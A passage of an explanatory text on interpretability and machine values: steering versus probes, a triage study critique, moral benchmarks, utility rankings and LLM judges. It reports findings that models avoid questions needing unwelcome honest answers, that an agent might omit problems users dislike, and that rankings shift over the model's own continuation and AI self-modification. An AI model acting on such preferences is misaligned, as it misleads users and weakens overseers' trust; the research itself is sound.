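Steering can also test whether a model uses a piece of information, much as shifting activations along a truth direction did. A common procedure is:

1. Collect two groups of examples that differ in the relevant respect, such as cases in which the model recognised a danger and cases in which it missed one.
2. Average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector d.
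3. Add d to the residual stream at the same layer, at a chosen strength α:

   new h = h + α · d / ‖d‖

4. Let the model continue, and check whether its output changes in the expected direction.

Dividing by the length of d means that α alone sets the size of the change, so we can compare the result with that of a random vector of the same size. We need this comparison because any large enough disturbance can change an output. If the random vector changes answers as often as d does, the effect can't come from the information that d is supposed to represent.

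Adding α · d / ‖d‖ to a model's activations changes the score of a linear probe with weights w by α · (w·d) / ‖d‖, which is zero only if d and w are at right angles. But the model's output changes only if the later layers respond to d.

In the grid-world study, the model's activations were easy to read but hard to steer with. From the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning, Okcu and colleagues could predict quite well how decided the model was about its next move. Yet adding a vector associated with a particular move to these activations led to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector. Replacing all the activations at these 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

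Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Adding a sentence that named the model's second choice as the correct move made the model switch to it in every case where the probability of its original move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases. When the model received the grid from one decision and the reasoning from another, it also assigned a much higher probability to the move from the reasoning than to the move from the grid.

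The written reasoning clearly influences the choice, though a sentence that names the right move is close to an instruction. The failure of steering is weaker evidence, because the information may affect the choice through a different layer or in a form that one vector can't change. The study also didn't check its steering method with a vector known to work on this model.

### Steering as a correction

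A vector that changes a few answers in the expected direction shows that the model uses something related to the vector, but a useful correction must fix many mistakes without causing new ones. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a correction in medical triage.

Two models judged whether each of 400 patient messages or case notes contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had classified 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 named concepts that people can adjust, detected 51, or 35%.

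A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried to use information inside the models to correct the missed cases. The table shows the main results, which for Steerling cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
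| Switching off random concepts | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

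The best result is 19 of 79, or 24%. At strength 1, steering did no better than a random vector. At strength 5, steering at layer 23 corrected ten more cases than it spoiled, while the random vector spoiled six more than it corrected, so the steering vector seems to carry relevant information. But Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at strength 10, so the best result has no control.

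The 24% figure may also be too high. The researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and the comparison leaves out the benign cases. A program that called every message an emergency would correct all 79 misses, and steering a model towards warnings could similarly make it send more healthy patients to hospital.

The sparse autoencoder result is also suspicious, because not a single output changed, even when Basu and colleagues changed random features or doubled the normal strength. They had replaced the residual stream with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least some outputs. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an error in the set-up could also explain the result. Testing an intervention known to change the output would have settled the question.

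A good probe can still be useful when steering fails. Basu and colleagues suggest that it could run alongside the model and pass suspicious cases to a person. For this, the probe only needs to be accurate, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads.

### How large the triage gap is

Basu and colleagues calculated a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action by subtracting the share of hazards detected (45%) from the AUROC (98.2%). These are different quantities, because AUROC takes false alarms into account, whereas the share of hazards detected doesn't and depends on the threshold for flagging a hazard.

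A yes-or-no output also has an AUROC, which is the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of benign cases it doesn't flag. For Qwen this is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or about 0.65, so the gap on the same scale is about 33 points.

The grading method inflates even this figure. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the response contained certain phrases, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt asked the model to advise a care coordinator, so it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the list. When the responses were graded with a better list, Qwen's detection rate was 72.9%, and Basu and colleagues' own measure of the gap fell from 53 to 25 points. At least 40 of the 79 supposed misses were therefore detections. The steering vector was calculated from the difference between cases graded as detected and cases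 graded as missed, so it may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

Another 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, and the right response to these might not include any of the emergency phrases. The probe could learn from its labels that these cases counted as hazards, but the model had only a general instruction.

Another problem is that the hazards and the benign cases came mostly from different sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, and the rest came from real messages. A classifier that called every physician-written case a hazard, without understanding any medicine, would have an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256) / 2, or about 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report how well the probe did on each source separately.

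If the probe's AUROC of 0.982 was calculated over all 400 cases together, we can work out a minimum for the physician-written cases alone. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 1.8% of them wrongly, or roughly 670 pairs. Physicians wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all the errors were among these, the probe would have ranked about 92% of them correctly, so the source of the cases can't account for the whole result. Qwen's own output, with the original list of phrases, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the physician-written cases.

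It's less clear that the probe detected anything the model had computed. The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. The probe used an average over all the tokens, so it may have relied largely on words that are common in descriptions of emergencies. A classifier trained only on the text would test this, but the study didn't include one. The results are evidence that a trained classifier can extract more from these cases than Qwen reports, but 53 points is not a sound estimate of the gap.

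### A procedure for testing use

These studies suggest a procedure for testing whether a model uses a particular piece of information. The example here is a triage model that receives a message from a patient who is allergic to penicillin and has just been prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

1. Show that the information is available. Ask the model in several wordings whether amoxicillin is safe for this patient, or train a probe with the controls described earlier, including a classifier that sees only the text. Use the same cases in which the model has to act.
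2. Show that the information bears on the choice. Write a second message that is identical except that the patient has no allergy. The right advice should differ between the two. If it doesn't, the model's advice can't reveal whether it uses the information.
3. Measure knowledge and action on the same scale, with the same cases and the same treatment of false alarms. Have a person check a sample of the responses, because a list of phrases may miss correct advice.
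4. Intervene. Begin by adding or removing the allergy in the prompt, which tests whether the model responds to the fact at all. Then steer the activations with a vector calculated from other patients, and decide in advance which change in the advice would count as success.
5. Repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same strength. Count the mistakes that each one corrects, the correct answers that it spoils and the false alarms that it adds.

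If the chosen vector changes the advice in the expected direction much more often than random vectors do, the model probably uses the information in this task. If both change it equally often, the experiment provides no evidence of use, however accurate the probe is. If neither has any effect, the researcher should first try an intervention known to work on the model, to rule out a fault in the set-up. If removing the allergy from the prompt changes the advice but steering doesn't, the model responds to the allergy, and the researcher has probably steered the wrong layer or direction.

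## Using a language model to represent values or norms

Most of the earlier experiments used facts that someone could look up. Values and norms are different because people disagree about them. Norms are rules about how one ought to behave, such as the rule that doctors keep their patients' illnesses confidential. Developers also want to use what models have stored about values and norms, and what they need from it depends on the use.

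A language model can serve as a record of what people value. For example, it might estimate how many people in Nigeria or Germany think it is acceptable for a doctor to tell an employer about an employee's illness. To do this, the model's information has to match the answers people would give, including how much they disagree.

A model can also judge particular cases, such as whether a doctor was wrong to share a patient's medical information with the patient's employer. Its verdict should change if the patient had consented, but not if someone rewords the case or lists the possible answers in a different order.

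Finally, a model can be an agent that should itself follow the norm. If it handles a clinic's mail and a patient's employer asks for a diagnosis, it has to detect that the norm applies, even though nobody has asked it a moral question. It also has to follow the norm when doing so conflicts with another goal, such as answering every letter helpfully.

### Predicting moral judgements

Early work mostly tested whether models could predict people's moral judgments. ETHICS, a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Models at the time predicted many labels correctly, but far from all. The benchmark leaves out cases on which annotators disagreed, so even a perfect score would show little about contested norms.

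Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million judgements and gave a short verdict on any situation a user typed in. Its verdicts often seemed sensible, but users soon found they could reverse some by adding a harmless-sounding phrase.

Wording still matters for much newer models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person but saves five. The original prompt named the problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and always listed "Yes" before "No". A request for advice can trigger a safety refusal or an attempt to please the user, and a famous name can trigger a memorised answer. With a prompt that avoided these flaws, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer of pulling the lever 99% to 100% of the time, and all four OpenAI models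 in the study agreed. The apparent differences in their moral outlooks had therefore come largely from the prompt.

Models can agree with each other without being morally competent. People disagree about some trolley cases, and a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time reproduces one side of that disagreement. This may be acceptable when the model is used as a judge and has to choose one answer, but it makes the model a poor record of people's opinions.

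### Models as records of opinion

Models have also matched survey results poorly in direct comparisons. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had models portray the values of different countries on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals clustered near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from the survey data. Such a model may have stored the fact that countries differ and still produce nearly the same profile for all of them.

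*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by instructing them to answer 180 questions from international opinion surveys as people from 15 countries would. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. Optimising the prompt on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times, so another country's answers were still, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than a model's answers.

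The comparison may be somewhat harsh. A country's result combines many people's answers, while a model picks one point on a four-point scale. Averages tend to lie closer together than single answers. Asking a model what share of people would choose each option would be a fairer test of what it has stored about public opinion, because role-play also requires it to turn that information into one person's answer.

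### Coherent preferences under one question format

As a judge or an agent, a model would be more predictable if it ranked outcomes in a stable way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to balance out any preference for a position. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible:

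P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, the other option has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the activations. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

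Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such a rate, they fit a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Two numbers of lives are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is therefore

rate = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

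With a = 1 and a difference of 2.3 between b₁ and b₂, the exchange rate is about 10. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives the same rate. The less a model's choices depend on how many people are saved, the larger the exchange rate produced by a slight preference for one country. A rate of ten lives for one may therefore reflect either a strong preference for one country or a weak response to the number of people saved.

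### Why the same model can look stable and unstable

Khan and colleagues suspected that the unequal values placed on lives came from the question format, which gave the model no way to express indifference. They asked GPT-4o about pairs of countries from the same list, using a four-point scale without a neutral option and a five-point scale with one. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

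This doesn't settle which answer reflects the model better. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and developers may well have trained it to do so. But a forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a consistent result. For example, someone who doesn't care which of two identical tins of soup they buy may still always take the one on the right. Such a leaning would matter if the model had to choose between two patients and couldn't declare a tie, but it isn't evidence that the model treats one life as worth ten others.

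Models' answers are also unstable in ways that don't involve neutral options. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in the opinion surveys, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. Either change often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. The models' ratings of some values changed considerably when they had to give reasons first.

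Both sets of findings can be right because they concern different properties. Preferences are coherent if the choices fit a single ranking, and stable if the ranking stays the same when the situation changes. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option has coherent preferences, but translating the options into another language may change its whole ranking. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text before the question, but they didn't check what happens when the model makes its choices as part of a larger task.

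In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes in five settings: without any task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

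The high correlation comes largely from easy comparisons. In every setting, models ranked curing Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war, and large differences like this dominate a correlation over 50 varied outcomes. Rankings within a subject were less stable, especially those concerning human lives, animals and the model's own continuation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

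Exchange rates varied more than ranks across the five settings. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some pairs varied far more, but the typical figure is more informative because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

Rewording the prompt had much less effect than changing the setting. With a 70-billion-weight Llama model, rankings of countries differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between settings, 10% between paraphrases and 5% between sampling temperatures. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models changed their own preferences or estimated what a Reddit poster would choose. In either case, a safety test in one setting may not predict what a model does in another, which is a problem for developers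 who rely on its choices.

### Stated values and chosen actions

An agent's actions also need to fit the values it states. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this with seven models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health or religion, and asked about 56 values in each of the 132 situations, which gives 7,392 pairs of a stated value and an action.

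In one task, the model rated how far it agreed with a value, such as "social power" in matters of health in Nigeria. In another, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. One action expressing social power was to make all decisions about a family's health care and ensure that everyone followed them. The researchers averaged the model's responses over eight wordings of each task and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

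The study's main measure, which it calls the alignment rate, was 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, the best model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst. It's easy to misread this as agreement in 56% and 18% of cases. The rate is an F1 score that treats "disagree" as the result to be detected:

F1 = 2 × pairs with "disagree" twice / (2 × pairs with "disagree" twice + mismatched pairs)

Pairs in which the model agreed with the value and chose the matching action don't count, although they are by far the most common. The stated value and the action differed in only 15.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 19.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and between 14% and 17% for the other models.

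The share of matches is misleading too, because a model that agrees with nearly everything in both tasks will match most of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value in words about 1,540 times but chose a rejecting action only about 190 times. Two unrelated sets of answers with these proportions would match in about 78% of pairs, and the model's answers matched in 81%. For GPT-4o mini, the match expected by chance is about 71%, and the actual match was 84.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were therefore almost unrelated to its stated values, while GPT-4o mini's were clearly but imperfectly related to them.

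A mismatch between the values a model endorses and the actions it chooses isn't always a fault. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly when it disagreed with them, rather than always support them. Many loyal people would do the same. The "actions" were sentences to choose from, so the study compares two kinds of questionnaire answer and doesn't observe how a model behaves.

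Newer studies also find a gap between the values models state and how they act. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten frontier models and a group of people the same questionnaire about values, followed by choices in concrete scenarios. Answers and choices corresponded only modestly in both models and people, so a gap alone doesn't show that models lack values in some way that people don't. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models write dialogue in 4,941 scenarios, which is closer to ordinary use than picking a sentence. The dialogue often failed to reflect the values the models had stated, even when they reasoned explicitly about those values first.

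### Whether preferences influence what models do

A model's rankings of outcomes might also influence its work, as a person may try harder for a good cause. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences among countries, religions, animal species and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were coherent.

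The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the text won. Each task appeared twice, once with an outcome the model ranked high and once with one it ranked low. Three other models, which didn't see the promise, compared the two texts in both orders.

The text written for the model's preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it. Texts written with a promise to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome, even with refusals excluded. Promised outcomes can therefore affect the quality of a model's work, but a model's own ranking of them didn't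 predict when they would.

Preferences had more influence when the model could choose its task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two questions or two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would pick one over an otherwise similar question about 14% of the time. Every model also tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements.

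These results are compatible, since choosing a task and working hard at it are different behaviours. A model that has to answer every question can't avoid the unwelcome ones, but an agent that decides which problems to report to its user might leave out those the user would rather not hear about, even if it rates honesty highly in a questionnaire.

### Recognising an association and deciding by it

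A norm often applies only because of a fact about the people involved, and a model may store that fact without using it. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) tested four small open models, each before and after chat training, on questions from a benchmark on cultural appropriation. In one question, a festival is choosing a presenter for a talk on feng shui, and the options are a Chinese person, an equally experienced white American, or either. The benchmark's correct answer is "the Chinese person" because feng shui has cultural significance for that person.

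To test recognition, the researchers removed the scenario and asked the models which of the two identities was more associated with the item, again offering "neither" as a third option. The table shows how often each model picked the associated identity in the two tasks, and how often it correctly answered "neither" when both identities were unrelated to the item.

| Model | Recognises the association (%) | Decides by it (%) | Gap (points) | Correct "neither" (%) |
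|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat | 85.3 | 26.7 | 58.5 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 88.8 | 26.0 | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 83.8 | 60.6 | 23.2 | 72.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, chat | 93.2 | 71.0 | 22.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 80.9 | 25.0 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 91.0 | 59.3 | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 80.1 | 43.9 | 36.3 | 52.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | 94.4 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 25.9 |

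The last column shows that the models also named an identity when neither of the two was associated with the item. The chat version of Nemo did this 62% of the time, which makes its score of 93.2% less impressive. However, when one of the two was associated with the item and the models named an identity, they named the right one in 90% to 97% of cases, so they weren't guessing between the two.

Some of this knowledge does affect the model's answer. In each architecture, Floro and Benedetto found two or three attention heads that link the associated identity to the item. Cutting these links reduced the identity's influence on the answer by 9% to 23%. In the chat models, cutting links in random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Strengthening the links moderately made three of the four chat models follow the benchmark about 2 percentage points more often. Strengthening them further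 made the models favour an identity even for neutral subjects such as cryptocurrency trading.

A larger effect wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. A model that answers "either could be chosen" may be following another norm, that ethnicity shouldn't decide who gets work. Floro and Benedetto call the right answer a normative question and don't treat the benchmark's labels as the truth. The gap of 22 to 63 points shows that the models can recognise an association without basing their decisions on it. Measuring the models can't settle whether they should, because that depends on which norm ought to take priority.

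### Probing for a contested norm

The same difficulty affects probes. To train a probe to predict whether an action is wrong, a researcher needs labelled examples. For questions about confidentiality, the labels might come from a professional code, and the probe would then predict what the code forbids. No such authority exists for questions about eating meat or assisted dying. If the labels come from a majority of annotators, the probe may learn to predict what most of these annotators would think, even if the model also represents something else relevant to the question.

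This resembles the problem of latent knowledge, where a reporter may learn to predict what a person would conclude. Whether a diamond is in a vault, however, is a matter of fact, so the person can be proved wrong, and researchers can build test cases where they know the answer. For a contested norm, the annotators' opinion may be the only standard. Methods without labels don't avoid the difficulty, because a consistent vegetarian's views and a consistent meat-eater's views can both satisfy the rule that a claim and its negation aren't both true.

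A researcher can instead specify whose opinion the probe should predict. "Most Germans in this survey think this is wrong" can be checked against the survey results, and a probe for it could help researchers use the model as a record. The probes of Mazeika and colleagues also have a clear target, since they are trained on the model's own choices. They predict what the model will prefer, which helps researchers anticipate its behaviour but doesn't show whether the preference is right.

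### Changing a norm

People similarly disagree about what should follow from editing a norm. The consequences can be unclear even for an invented fact. If an editor makes a model treat eating animals as wrong, it could follow that leather is wrong too, or that leather is acceptable when the animal died naturally. It could also follow that cats should eat plants, or that the norm applies only to people. Moral philosophers disagree about all of these, so a test with one set of correct answers would measure agreement with its author. An editor can still specify the intended consequences in advance, as lawmakers do with exceptions to a law, and test for those.

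Mazeika and colleagues set the target with a procedure rather than a list of answers. They retrained a model so that its choices would match those of a citizen assembly, a group selected to represent the population. They report that this reduced political bias and generalized to new scenarios. But the assembly was synthetic, with citizen profiles drawn from US census data. If a language model supplies the citizens' preferences, any weaknesses in how it represents public opinion will carry over to the target. The findings about settings and incentives also suggest further tests, for example of whether the new preferences persist when the model writes a news article and whether they affect its actions.

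Training on synthetic documents could in principle implant a norm as well as a fact, but Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims when they used this method to study belief depth. Documents that take a norm for granted may teach a model that the people in them follow it, and the model can store that fact without following the norm itself. In the auditing game described earlier, the researchers trained the model on documents and then trained it further to act on what it had read.

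A test of an implanted norm would therefore have to cover all three uses. After reading thousands of documents from a world in which lending money to friends is shameful, a model might correctly predict that people there would disapprove of such a loan. It might also condemn the loan if asked for its own view. A harder test is to ask it to arrange one for a user who never mentions the norm, and see whether it hesitates. Larger models often treat implanted facts as true in new contexts, so a correct prediction seems likely, but existing experiments give little reason to assume the model would hesitate.

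### Understanding values and being moved by them

Researchers disagree about whether a model's knowledge of human values makes AI easier to align with them. In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that it does. He pointed out that earlier writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to write down what people value in a form a machine could use. A programmer can't list everything that matters in a good outcome, and a machine that pursues an incomplete list may do great harm. But GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people in ordinary cases, and anyone could ask it for these judgements. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than those writers expected.

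Some of the writers he had in mind, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replied that they had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. They think the difficulty is getting a system to care about what it understands. Rob Bensinger made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Similarly, a fraudster may understand honesty very well and use that understanding to deceive people.

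Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that developers now have something close to a usable specification of values, which they can build into training or use to check plans. He didn't claim that understanding values makes a system pursue them. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the earlier arguments claimed, but the two sides still disagree about how much such a specification helps in practice.

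Mazeika and colleagues are more worried. They describe how interest in teaching machines human values declined once language models seemed to have learned common norms from text, but argue that the old concern remains because models also form preferences that nobody intended. Zhou and Ackerman's evidence that such preferences didn't motivate better work makes them look less like goals. It is equally a reason not to assume that good preferences will guide an agent.

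The gaps between recognising a norm and acting on it support the claim that knowing the norm isn't enough, but they don't show that the knowledge is useless. If a model already represents what confidentiality requires, training it to keep secrets may take fewer examples and generalise better to unusual cases than training a model without that knowledge. Comparing two such models would test this better than measuring the gaps again. Even if the knowledge did help, that wouldn't resolve Yudkowsky's concern that much more capable systems might behave well in training for other reasons.

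A specification of values also has to remain accurate when a system searches for plans that satisfy it. A language model may judge ordinary cases well, but such a search can end up selecting plans that the model wrongly approves. The model's judgments can change with the order of the options or the kind of text it is writing, which suggests that such plans wouldn't be hard to find.

### Judges that fail as agents

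A model that doesn't reliably follow a norm may still be good at spotting violations. A model acting as a judge is asked directly about the norm, whereas one acting as an agent has to notice the issue while pursuing another goal. Earlier experiments found the same difference outside ethics, where models pointed out that a question was faulty when asked about it but otherwise answered it.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* offers some direct support. Its system of several cooperating models could intervene while a model was reasoning about its values, or check the finished dialogue against the stated values and rewrite it. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more. For the clinic's mail, a second model would read each outgoing letter and check only whether it reveals a patient's illness. If it judges that the letter does, the letter is not sent, so its verdict has an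 effect even if neither model would have followed the norm unprompted.

The case for using a language model as a judge is strongest where people can check its verdicts against clear rules. To test its verdicts on confidentiality, a clinic could write pairs of letters that differ only in whether the patient has consented, and count how often the verdict changes. It could then reverse the order of the options or ask for reasons first, neither of which should change the verdict. The clinic should also let the model answer that a case is unclear and pass those cases to a person, because a forced verdict can make a slight leaning look like a firm judgement.

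A judge built from the same model as the agent may share its mistakes. If both fail to recognise that "weekly dialysis" reveals an illness, the agent will send a letter containing the phrase. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk, but models trained on similar data can still make the same errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, so agreement between several model judges is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views independently.
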